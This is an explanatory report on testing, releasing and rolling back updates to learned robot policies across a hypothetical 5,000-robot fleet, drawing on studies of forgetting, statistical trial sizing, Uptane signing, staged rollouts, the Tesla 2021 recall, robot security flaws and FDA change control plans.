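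The rate also doesn't weigh flips by the harm they could do. Twenty missed grasps waste some time, but one heavy box on the edge of a shelf can injure someone. A release may also fail in a single rare situation, as when cars running Waymo's August 2025 release drove past stopped school buses. It makes sense to keep a separate list of hazardous cases and hold back any release that gets worse at one of them.

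An update can also make a policy less tolerant of disturbances, such as a displaced camera, even if it performs as well as before under normal conditions. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls the corresponding cases in image classifiers "robustness negative flips".

### Forgetting in vision-language-action models

Forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new ones. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues measured it on real robots. They trained the policy π0.5 on five single-arm tasks, one after another, with 500 demonstrations each, and scored each task from 0 to 100 with partial credit for completed steps. The first four tasks averaged 99 points just after the robot learned them and 18 points after it learned the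 fifth. The score for hanging a cup on a rack fell to zero. The final average over all five tasks was 31.4, compared with 86.9 for five policies that each learned only one task. A series of two-armed tasks gave a similar result.

Experience replay reduced forgetting by keeping some old recordings and mixing them into the new training. When one training batch in five came from old recordings, the final average rose to 97.2. Keeping only a tenth as many recordings still prevented nearly all forgetting. The share of batches drawn from old recordings mattered more than the number kept. With one batch in twenty, earlier tasks lost 21 points on average. With one in two, they kept their scores, but the policy learned new tasks less well.

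Replay also beat training on all tasks together for the same number of steps. Joint training averaged 82.6 on the single-arm tasks, and most of its deficit came from one task, pressing a button, so this is weak evidence against joint training in general.

Converting the policy's output into movement can also cause regressions. A policy outputs numbers in a standard range, and the software scales them using the range of movements in the training data. A release that changes this scale can alter every movement even if the weights stay the same. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they kept the first task's scale throughout, and found that skills transferred poorly with a new scale for each task.

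Results from simulation look more reassuring. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested π0 and another large model, GR00T N1.5, on the LIBERO tasks. When later training replayed about a fifth of the old data, success on earlier tasks fell by less than 3 percentage points on average, compared with 13 to 25 points for smaller networks without pretraining. Brief fine-tuning also restored skills that the large models seemed to have lost. That is useful for repair, but a robot in service may perform those tasks poorly until its policy is fine-tuned again.

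Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests understate forgetting because their tasks resemble one another, the models may have met them in pretraining, and researchers often set the movement scale using data from later tasks. These objections are sound, but the simulated and real-world results differ less than Zhu and colleagues suggest. Without replay, the models tested in simulation lost about 70 and 75 points on one group of tasks, compared with 81 points on real robots. Both studies support keeping old recordings.

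A policy can also keep its manual skill but lose its ability to follow instructions. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a policy fine-tuned on expert demonstrations of picking up objects regained most of its fine control but took a green cube when told to take the purple one. The researchers then added recordings of the policy's own attempts at a wider range of tasks, many of them unsuccessful. Success at picking up cubes rose from 65 percent with expert demonstrations alone to 90 percent.

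Replay protects only what the stored recordings contain. If a crouching person appears in one of every 10,000 recordings, a random sample of 2,000 has an 82 percent chance of including no crouching people. The maker should deliberately add recordings of rare hazards.

### Retraining on the experience of 96 robots

A fleet can supply its own training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the October 2026 study of 96 robots, tested this with two-armed AgiBot G2 robots and versions of π0. For each of five tasks, the researchers first trained a policy on human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then worked without further demonstrations, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

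The method learns from failures without copying them. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording that end a third of a second before the attempt stopped. It compares the camera images and joint angles in this clip with all stored successful attempts, including those of other robots, and allows for differences in speed. It then selects the ten closest matches, extends each by a second in both directions, and makes these passages more likely to appear in training. If many robots fail while inserting a plug, the policy thus gets more practice on successful insertions. The priority *w* of a passage changes with each new failure:

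*w* ← 0.88*w* + *m*

Here *m* is how much of the passage the new matches cover, so the influence of old failures fades. The updated policy goes back to the robots, and their next attempts produce new successes and failures.

The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots supplying data | Success before | Success after |
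| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The average rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent, about 17 points above that of people who operated the robots remotely. The gain for flowers is one trial in 120 and could be chance, but the gains for charging and packaging are far too large for that. All 96 robots contributed only to phone packaging. They made 9,834 attempts in one day, and collection continued through 30 faults on 22 robots.

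The study also found that training with data from eight robots made the policies for stool assembly and phone packaging worse. With 16 robots, phone packaging improved to 86.7 percent. When the researchers switched off the matching and drew on all successful attempts equally, it only reached 64.2 percent, 15 percentage points below the starting version. A maker therefore can't assume that further training on successful attempts is harmless.

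The study measured reliability only by task success. Operators monitored safety during data collection, but the results don't include counts of contacts, excessive forces or near misses. Even if all 600 final trials passed without an injury, the rule of three would only show that the injury rate was below about one in 200 trials. The success label also creates a risk, because a robot that brushes someone's hand and still packs the phone counts as successful, and the method would train the policy to repeat that movement. A maker that uses such data should exclude successful attempts with hard contacts or scanner stops.

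Each task also had its own policy, so the experiment could not show whether practice at packaging phones makes a policy worse at folding clothes. All the robots were the same model. The two test robots reduce the risk that a policy works only on the robots used to train it, but testing on them does not cover three hardware revisions or years of wear.

### From recorded data to supervised trials

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, so that a bad candidate policy fails before it moves a real arm.

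Log replay needs the fewest resources of these tests. Engineers feed recorded pictures and joint angles to the new policy and compare its planned movements with those of the old one. At 67 milliseconds per decision, one processor can handle a million recorded decisions in about 19 hours. This test would have revealed the changed outputs in the UR5 experiment. But the recorded pictures don't change in response to the new policy's movements. If it turns left where the old one turned right, the next picture still shows the view after the right turn. Log replay can therefore show where the policies differ, but often not which is better.

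In simulation, the scene reacts to what the robot does. Engineers can start the old and new policies from thousands of identical scenes, and they can turn the camera, reword the instruction or put a person in the way without danger. They should include every hazard the fleet has met before. A simulator can still understate a fault, as LIBERO did with a displaced robot base when it used its usual coordinates, so good results in simulation justify only moving on to the next test.

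Bench tests use the robot's real computer, cameras and controllers, with the arm clamped or the motors disconnected. They reveal timing and communication faults, like the one between two chips that made some Teslas brake without cause after an October 2021 release. If a larger policy needs 120 milliseconds per decision instead of 67, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 8 centimetres further before it can react. Engineers also deliberately delay and interrupt messages. The software for the 96 robots labels each request with the process that sent it and discards late answers, because a movement calculated for an earlier scene could be wrong for the current one.

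In the supervised trials that come next, the robots do real tasks in a closed-off area, slowly at first, with dummies in place of people and a supervisor at the emergency stop. The old and new policies take turns on the same robots in random order, so that a change in the light or a worn gripper affects both equally. Since robots of the same model can respond differently to the same policy, each revision needs several test robots, including worn ones.

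The trials have to cover every validated configuration. Suppose that a new policy raises success on revisions B and C from 96 to 99.25 percent but lowers it on revision A from 96 to 88 percent, perhaps because revision A has an older camera. Revision A makes up a fifth of the fleet, so average success is

0.2 × 88 + 0.8 × 99.25 = 97 percent

The fleet's average success rate has risen by a percentage point. At 60 tasks per robot per day, the fleet's failures fall from 12,000 to 9,000 a day, but those of revision A triple from 2,400 to 7,200. A maker that looks only at the average would release this policy. If it tested each revision, it could send the policy to B and C and keep A on the old release, though it would then have to maintain two policies.

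The last step is to retest the monitors and safety functions with the new policy. A monitor that uses the policy's internal features needs new thresholds and often has to be retrained. The scanner and brakes have not changed, but the new policy may use them under different conditions. If the robot now drives with its arm stretched 30 centimetres further forward, the scanner zone has to grow by 30 centimetres. If it carries heavier boxes at full speed, the stopping distance of 1.05 metres may no longer hold. The technician therefore repeats the stop test with the fastest movement and heaviest load that the new release allows.

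When a test reveals a regression, engineers have to find its cause in the training data. Agia describes a method called CUPID that estimates how much each demonstration contributed to a policy's successes and failures. Engineers can then remove the harmful demonstrations and retrain, but the new policy has to go through all the tests again.

### How many trials a comparison takes

The number of trials depends mainly on how small a difference the maker wants to detect. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each policy needs about

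*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between two equally good policies (the significance level), and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that exists (the power). Distinguishing 98 from 96 percent takes 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 trials per policy. For 60 against 70 percent, Gao and colleagues give about 356. Robotics researchers usually run between 10 and 60.

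A robot in the invented fleet does 60 tasks in eight hours, so 1,140 trials take 152 hours. Running that many trials for both policies on each of 20 kinds of task and three revisions takes about 18,000 robot hours, or some 60 robots for the whole eight-week release period. That is only 1.2 percent of the fleet, but people would have to reset the scenes. Large regressions take far fewer trials to detect. About 180 trials of each policy are enough to reveal the fall from 96 to 88 percent on revision A.

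Testing both policies on the same cases also reduces the number of trials needed, because cases with the same outcome under both don't show which policy is better. McNemar's test, the usual method for such pairs, compares the negative flips with the positive ones. If a rise from 96 to 98 percent comes from positive flips in 3 percent of cases and negative flips in 1 percent, about 780 pairs are enough instead of 1,140. The saving depends on placing the objects almost identically each time, which is easy in simulation but laborious on a real table.

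Before a release, the maker should require positive evidence that the new policy is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. A test that finds no significant difference is not enough, because it may have been too small to detect one. If both policies succeed in 96 percent of attempts, ruling out a drop of more than one percentage point takes about 4,750 trials of each, again with 80 percent power and a 5 percent risk of accepting a policy that is worse by the full margin.

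Dangerous errors are rarer still. If a robot running the old policy leaves a heavy box on the edge of a shelf once in 10,000 tasks, detecting a doubling takes about 235,000 trials per policy. The maker can instead test the robot in a difficult situation, such as with a nearly full shelf. If the error then happens in 5 percent of attempts under the old policy and 10 percent under the new one, about 430 trials per policy are enough to detect the doubling. This works only for hazards that somebody has thought of, and it does not measure how often the error happens in normal service.

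### Stopping a comparison early

If engineers check the results of an ordinary statistical test while the trials are running and stop once the answer seems clear, each look gives them another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If two policies are equally good and a team checks at the 5 percent level after every 100 trials, up to 1,000, it will find a false difference about 19 percent of the time. Adding trials after an inconclusive result causes the same problem.

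Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP, designed for small numbers of robot trials. The team first chooses the largest number of trials it can run and the total risk of a false alarm it accepts. The software divides this risk equally among the trials, so with at most 500 trials and a total risk of 5 percent, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points. For every possible pair of success counts, the software calculates in advance whether the team should declare the new policy better, declare it worse or continue testing. It makes the sets of counts that end testing as large as it can while keeping the total risk within the limit, whatever success rate the two policies might share.

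On a real two-armed robot that folded towels, one policy succeeded in 56 percent of 50 attempts and a version trained further succeeded in 92 percent. STEP would have reached a decision after about 20 trials of each. Policies with similar success rates still take many more trials to compare. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 percent of attempts, 100 trials of each were too few to reach a decision, and the researchers estimate that about 500 would be needed. In a simulated comparison on three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy instead of 1,500. The easy comparisons ended early, which left time for the hard ones.

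A later method also uses partial success. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give each attempt a score *s* between 0 and 1 and keep a running measure of evidence *X*, which starts at 1:

*X* ← *X* × [1 + *ξ*(*s*_new − *s*_old)]

The factor *ξ*, between 0 and 1, comes from the earlier trials and sets how strongly the next pair counts. If the new policy is no better, *X* does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop testing as soon as *X* reaches 20. On recorded evaluations, which included more than 4,500 attempts on real robots, the method needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

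For a safety decision, the score should include how the robot behaved as well as how far it got in the task, with deductions for hard contacts or excessive speed. Both methods also assume that trials are independent and come from the same conditions. They account for chance, but not for differences between the test room and the customers' buildings.

### Frozen, modular or retrained policies

A maker could avoid this work by never changing the policy. A frozen policy has no regressions, and evidence about it accumulates. After three years without a serious injury, the 30 million hours would all come from the same weights, whereas a release every eight weeks would spread them over about 20 policies. But known errors would stay in the fleet, and wear and new surroundings would gradually make the old evidence less relevant. Freezing suits a robot with a narrow task in a stable building better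 than one that has to handle new products every month.

Small add-on modules are a compromise. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix *W*₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and *B* and *A* share an inner dimension of 32, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using such modules on three groups of simulated LIBERO tasks. The models learned by reinforcement, trying the tasks and receiving a signal for success.

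| Training method | Success on trained tasks | Forgetting | Change on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One module, tasks in turn | 81 to 93% | −2.4 to 1.0 points | +3.3 to +5.8 points |
| A separate module per task | 80 to 92% | 0 | 0 |
| One module, all tasks together | 86 to 96% | | −0.3 to +8.0 points |

Training a separate module for each task prevents forgetting, because training one doesn't change the others, but it also means that improving one doesn't improve the rest. A single module trained on the tasks in turn forgot very little here, even without replay. That result depended on combining a large pretrained model, low-rank modules and reinforcement learning; removing any one of them significantly increased forgetting. The result also comes only from simulation, and reinforcement learning on real robots requires many failed attempts, some of which could be dangerous.

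Separate modules make updates much easier to test. If only the module for opening cartons changes, the robot's other tasks run on the same weights as before, and the maker can limit most trials to cartons. The maker still has to check that the robot picks the right module for each instruction, since a wrong choice is a new way to fail. An error in the shared network, such as overlooking crouching people, remains in every task until the maker retrains the network or corrects the error in each module. With 20 tasks and three revisions, the maker must also track up to 60 combinations of task and revision.

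Full retraining can correct such shared errors and use everything the fleet has learned, but it puts every behaviour at risk and requires the whole series of tests. Retraining every eight weeks means 78 rounds of testing on three revisions over the life of the fleet. Retraining the shared network once a year would cut this to about 12 rounds.

The best of these choices for the invented fleet seems to be retraining the policy once a year, with replay and complete tests, and adding separate modules for new tasks in between. The evidence is thin because nobody has compared the three approaches on real robots over several years. The maker should not wait for the next retraining to address urgent hazards. It can lower a speed limit or exclude a task from the operating conditions within days, without changing the policy's weights.

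## Delivering an update and undoing it

After a release passes its tests, the maker has to deliver it to 5,000 robots in hundreds of buildings and may have to remove it quickly. Over-the-air updates, which deliver new software over a network without a workshop visit, make both possible within hours, but they can spread a fault just as fast. Carmakers' methods for proving where software came from work for a learned policy with hardly any change. Sending a release to a few machines first also works, although it reveals only frequent faults. Reinstalling the old release cannot undo everything the new one did.

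### From the maker to one robot

Suppose that a revision B robot in the invented fleet runs release 40 and is due to receive release 41. The maker packs the policy's weights, the rest of the software and the monitor's thresholds into one file, called an image. With 3 billion weights of two bytes each, the policy alone takes up 6 gigabytes. The update then goes through these steps:

1. The maker calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The robot holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one.
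2. The robot reports its hardware and current software to the maker's server, which selects the image tested for that configuration.
3. The robot downloads the image while it works and stores it in a second partition, a separate section of its storage. The first partition keeps release 40.
4. It checks the signature, the hash and whether the image fits its hardware. If any check fails, it deletes the image and stays on release 40.
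5. It waits until it can restart safely, on its charger with the gripper empty and the arm lowered onto a rest.
6. It starts from the second partition and tests itself.
7. If the self-test succeeds, the robot reports its new version to the maker and goes back to work. If the test fails or the computer does not start, a small start-up program switches back to the first partition.

A two-legged robot should sit down or hang from a frame before step 6.

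The hash reveals a damaged file but not a mistake in how the robot uses it. To catch such mistakes, the robot can run the new policy on a few hundred stored pictures during the self-test and compare the planned movements with those the maker recorded on the test bench. A wrong movement scale or an unsuitable graphics driver would show up as a difference. The robot then tests its brakes and moves its arm slowly through a reference program.

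The 6-gigabyte image takes 16 minutes to download at 50 megabits per second, but 100 robots sharing that connection in one building would need 27 hours. A local server can instead download the image once and send it to the robots. This is safe because each robot checks the signature and hash of its own copy.

### Two servers and four kinds of key

A single signing key would be a weak defence, since anyone who stole it could send software to the whole fleet. Uptane, an open standard for updating cars and other ground vehicles, is designed to limit what attackers can do if they take over a server or steal some of the keys.

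It divides the work between two servers. The Image repository lists every genuine image. People manage it and keep its most important keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The Director repository determines which machine should install which image. It answers thousands of machines automatically, so most of its keys have to be online. A machine that performs the full check installs an image only if the signed information from both servers matches.

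Each server has four kinds of key. The last column gives the number of signatures that Uptane's deployment guide suggests for the Image repository.

| Key | What it signs | What it protects against | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The list of valid keys | Continued use of a stolen key | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | Each image's size and hash, and usually the hardware it fits | Altered or unsuitable software | 3 of 4 |
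| Snapshot | Which lists of images belong together | Mixing software from different releases | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | Hiding a new release from the machine | 1 of 2 |

An attacker who takes over the invented fleet's Director can give signed orders but cannot create a new image that the robots will accept, because that also requires the Image repository's offline keys. An order to install revision C's policy on a revision B robot fails because the robot compares the hardware named in the image's description with its own. An order to install an old release with a known fault also fails, because each release carries a counter and the robot rejects any number lower than its current one. The attacker can still withhold updates or try to combine genuine images that do not work together.

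Small controllers, such as those in a robot's joints, may be too slow to run all these checks. Uptane lets them check only the Director's targets signature. Someone with the key used for that signature and access to the robot's internal network could then install malicious software on these controllers.

Recovery from a stolen key can be slow. The maker uses the root keys to replace the others, but Uptane's guide still recommends updating every affected vehicle by hand, because it is hard to confirm that a compromised machine has accepted a remote repair. If 20 technicians each visited six robots a day, updating the hypothetical fleet would take 42 working days.

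A valid signature shows who released a policy and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the policy is safe. Uptane expressly does not cover malicious code that enters the software before signing. For a learned policy, the same gap includes tampered training recordings, which can produce harmful weights that the maker signs in good faith.

In *ICAN-Deploy*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a machine's identity the same through updates. They point out that most systems, including Uptane, treat each new version as a new identity, which could mean recertifying the robot after every update. Their identity code covers the names of a robot's abilities, such as "grasp", but not the versions, so a certificate tied to it remains valid after an update. This simplifies record-keeping, but it is a poor basis for certifying a learned policy, because a new version of "grasp"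 can behave quite differently. To check whether a robot still has its validated configuration, a maker needs a hash of the actual weights.

### Sending a release to a few robots first

In a staged rollout, the maker sends a release to increasingly large parts of the fleet and checks the results between steps. The maker can start by running the new policy in shadow mode, where it plans movements while the old policy still controls the robot, so there is no risk of new movements. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for a robot arm that requires a shadow run before the new version takes control. Shadow mode has the same weakness as log replay, which is that the new policy's plans do not affect the pictures it receives.

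The first real wave is small. Averaged over the calendar, 50 robots work about 820 hours in three days. If a fault strikes at random, once in *M* hours on average, the chance that it appears at least once in *H* hours is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*/*M*)

For a fault that occurs once per 1,000 hours, this gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.82), or 56 percent. The next table adds two larger waves, each lasting a week.

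| Robots with the new release | Hours so far | Once per 1,000 hours | Once per 10,000 hours | Once per 100,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50, for 3 days | 820 | 56% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 500, for 7 days | 20,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |
| 2,000, for 7 days | 97,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 62% |

After 17 days, the maker sends the release to the remaining 3,000 robots. By then, a fault that causes one serious injury per 100,000 hours, 100 times the fleet's target rate, still has a 38 percent chance of having caused none, so staging cannot make up for weak tests before release.

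By the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs on average once every *M* hours requires about 3*M* hours of work. For a fault that occurs once per 1,000 hours, that takes 180 robots three days or 50 robots 11 days. For one that occurs once per 100,000 hours, it takes the entire fleet 11 days, and delaying the rollout can't protect anyone once every robot has the update.

Some faults appear only after an update has run for several days, however many robots run it. If a program slowly fills the robot's memory and fails on the fifth day, running it on 5,000 robots for one day will not reveal the fault. A week is a sensible minimum for the larger waves because it includes every shift and the weekend.

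The choice of robots for the first wave also matters. A random sample of 50 would include about ten from revision A, which together work 160 hours in three days. If a fault occurs only in revision A, and only once per 1,000 hours, the first wave has just a 15 percent chance of revealing it. The maker should therefore choose a fixed number of robots from each revision, and include worn robots and robots from busy buildings.

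These figures assume that someone recognises the fault when it appears. Someone probably will if the robot does something it has never done before, but a fault that only makes a familiar event more common is much harder to recognise. Hard stops already occur about once per 10,000 hours, so the first wave would probably have none even if the new release doubled their rate.

The robots' surroundings can also change while the maker is comparing the new policy with the old one. If a new policy arrives in the same week as the Christmas rush, a comparison with the previous week is misleading. The maker can instead compare the updated robots with similar robots that stay on the old release in the same buildings on the same days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that staged rollout is standard for ordinary software, but that researchers have hardly studied it for learned models whose conditions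 are drifting.

Small waves help mainly by limiting the harm after the first sign of trouble. A fault that occurs once per 1,000 hours would occur 27 times a day in a fully updated fleet, but about once every four days in a wave of 50 robots. If the maker takes a day to recognise the problem and stop the release, the full fleet would have 27 further incidents, while the 50 robots would probably have none. Staging helps even more with faults that affect every machine at once, such as a failure to restart.

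### When a fix is urgent

Delaying an update is dangerous when the old release causes injuries. Suppose that robots running release 40 overlook crouching people and seriously injure someone once per 100,000 hours. During the 17 days of the staged rollout, robots still waiting for the fix work about 369,000 hours, enough for three or four serious injuries, while the target allows one a year.

The maker could shorten the rollout to a single wave of 500 robots for one day. Together they would run for 2,700 hours, with a 94 percent chance of revealing a new fault that occurs once per 1,000 hours. The other robots would cause 0.25 injuries on average that day. It is often safer to lower the robots' speed limit or suspend the dangerous task the same day, and then send the new policy through the normal waves.

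Even an update that only restricts what robots do needs a brief trial. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of threat-detection settings to its customers' Windows computers without first releasing it to a small group, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers needed repair by hand. Running a new speed limit on 50 robots for an hour would be enough to reveal whether it stops them from starting.

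### Tesla's release of 23 October 2021

One of the best-documented failed updates was to cars with learned perception. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent firmware 2021.36.5.2 to drivers with early access to Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that requires supervision. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), filed with NHTSA for recall 21V-846, describes what followed.

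The cars had two chips that exchanged data. One chip slept to save power in a standby mode and in Sentry Mode, which monitors the area around a parked car. With the new firmware, the two could lose communication when the sleeping chip woke up. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should have. When other vehicles were nearby, the networks could output negative speeds, which presumably made those vehicles seem to be closing in. The car could then sound a false collision warning or brake suddenly, and a following car might hit it.

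On Sunday morning, customers began reporting false warnings and braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. Elon Musk announced that day that the company was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily" (Claims Journal, 2021).

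By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction. They tested it overnight, began sending out version 2021.36.5.3 on Monday morning and switched the safety features back on in cars that installed it. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to recall the cars. When it filed the report on Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars had a corrected version.

In an amended filing that December, Tesla raised the count to 11,728 cars. It listed 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and said it knew of no crashes or injuries. Every car had a corrected version by 12 November.

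Tesla's early-access group of 11,728 cars was a large first wave, even though it was a small part of the fleet. The 39 reports were about one for every 300 cars. If each came from a different car, a wave of 1,000 cars would have had a 96 percent chance of producing at least one report in the same period, with less than a tenth as many cars at risk.

The speed of the repair depended on the kind of fault. Engineers could trigger the communication failure at will, so they could confirm overnight that they had fixed it. If retraining had made the networks slightly worse at recognising motorcycles in rain, one night would hardly have been enough to find the cause, retrain and test again. When an update to a learned policy goes wrong, the maker should expect to rely on the old release for weeks rather than a day.

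Switching off emergency braking also removed a protection against real collisions. That was defensible for a short time while a person was driving. A robot without a driver would have to stop working if its maker switched off the functions that keep it from hitting people.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Rolling a robot back to an earlier release does not undo what it has already done to its surroundings. By the end of the second wave, the robots in the invented example have done about 150,000 tasks with release 41. If they leave a heavy box on the edge of a shelf once in 1,000 tasks with that release, they have left about 150. Someone has to find the boxes that are still there, and the maker has to tell the warehouses where to look. Recordings made with the faulty release may also have entered the training data for the next one.

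If an update changes data formats, the old software may not work when the update is undone. Suppose release 41 converts each robot's map and calibration files to a format that release 40 cannot read. If the robot kept copies of the old files, it can use those, but they omit everything that has changed since the update. If a technician has replaced the robot's camera in that time, the robot would return to the old camera's calibration and might reach 14 millimetres to one side of its target. The maker can avoid this by having each release write both formats until the next release has proved reliable.

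The protection against old releases also blocks the maker's own rollback, because the robot rejects any lower release number, whether it comes from the maker or an attacker. Makers usually solve this by signing the old software again under a higher number, so that release 40's policy goes out as release 42. The robot can still return automatically to the first partition after a failed self-test, provided that it raises its counter only after the test succeeds.

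If release 41 also closed a security hole, going back to all of release 40 reopens it. The maker would rather restore only the old policy and keep the new security fixes, but nobody has tested that combination. The maker should test it before sending out release 41, which adds three configurations to the existing three, one for each revision.

A power cut or software crash during an update can leave a robot with the trial version active after the trial has ended. Qin and colleagues use a rollback routine that runs whenever the updating program encounters an error. They caused 50 crashes during trial updates of a simulated arm, and its identity code stayed the same every time. The routine cannot run if the computer loses power, so the robot also needs the start-up program that chooses between partitions. After any rollback, the robot should record which release was active and when, or the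 maker will attribute later incidents to the wrong release.

A rollback reaches only the robots that are online. If 2 percent of a 5,000-robot fleet is disconnected, 100 robots keep running the faulty release. The maker could program robots to slow down after several days without contact, but a long network failure would then slow every robot in a building.

### Attacks on robots and their updates

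Signed updates offer little protection if an attacker can get into the robot another way and replace the policy directly. Flaws in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, show that this risk is practical. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the Bluetooth set-up of several models that could give someone nearby full control. They had first contacted the company in May. A few days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

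In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the computer that controls the movement of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. One of them also started from Bluetooth range. Unitree had already fixed part of the problem in July by making its cloud service check who owned a robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed version of the robot's own software that fixed either flaw. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released a version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw, this one in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, and reported no known attacks using it.

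A maker can fix a security flaw in its cloud service for every robot at once, but a flaw in the robot itself remains until that robot installs an update. SharkNinja repaired a flaw in its robot vacuums entirely on its servers. Before the repair, an attacker could use the digital certificate from one vacuum to command others in the same region. Each robot in a fleet should have its own key that gives no authority over any other robot.

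Many robot flaws have no confirmed fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on a database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the security conference DEF CON. Only 127 of the 255 robot-specific records had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 percent of the AI software records. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could have serious physical consequences.

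In the safest design, the update system cannot change the scanner, brakes or speed limiter. An intruder who replaces the policy can still make the robot drop boxes, but cannot make it exceed its speed limit or stop the scanner from triggering the brakes. Changes to these safety functions should require a technician at the machine.

Governments can also block updates by accident. On 28 July 2026, the American telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from receiving the authorisation they generally need to be sold. Among the risks it cited was that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's summary, the government's reasons included an incident in which an outsider gained access to thousands of robots in American homes.

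Under existing rules, the decision would also have blocked software updates, including security fixes, for robots already authorised. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows updates until at least 1 January 2029 if they reduce harm to consumers. A foreign-made robot that entered service in July 2026 with a planned life of 12 years would have more than nine years left on that date, and its maker does not yet know whether it may send updates in those years.

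## Which changes need a regulator's approval

The FCC's waiver determines whether foreign makers may send updates at all. For most machines, the question is which updates need approval before release. A regulator can approve each change, approve a range of changes in advance, or let the maker certify its own product and answer for it later. Approving a range in advance suits robots that change every few weeks, but only if the maker can say beforehand what a change won't affect. Makers can usually do this for a separate module or a lower speed limit, but can hardly do it for a fully retrained policy.

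Approving every change separately would be too slow for the invented fleet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most medical device applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. The fleet gets a new release every 56 days, so release 42 would be ready before a regulator working at that speed had decided on release 41. The delay could also lead to injuries. If the old release seriously injures someone once per 100,000 hours, the fleet would cause about 25 serious injuries during a 90-day review unless the maker restricted the robots.

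Suppose some of the robots carry boxes of supplies in hospitals. Release 45 contains new weights that enable them to lift patients' meal trays from a trolley onto the overbed table. This brings new hazards, because the soup may be hot and the arm now moves above someone who may be unable to get out of the way. The steps the maker must take before sending this release depend on the country and the robot's legal category.

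### Plans for changing medical devices

A predetermined change control plan, once approved by the FDA, lets a maker release the changes it lists without a new application. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued guidance for devices with AI on 4 December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance covers all three main routes to the American market, including the strictest, which is for high-risk devices.

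FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The last column of the table shows what the maker might write about the trays.

| Part of the plan | Contents | Example for release 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the devices that will get it | Lift trays of up to 3 kg from a trolley to a bed table, on revisions B and C only |
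| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set beforehand | 3,000 trials per revision with a dummy in the bed and no hard contact |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Less lifting for nurses, but a risk of scalds and of worse performance at other tasks |

If the new policy fails a test in the protocol, the maker may not release it under the plan. By the rule of three, the example's pass mark of 3,000 trials without a hard contact shows only that such contacts occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 attempts. A robot that lifts 60 trays a day could pass and still have one about every 17 days.

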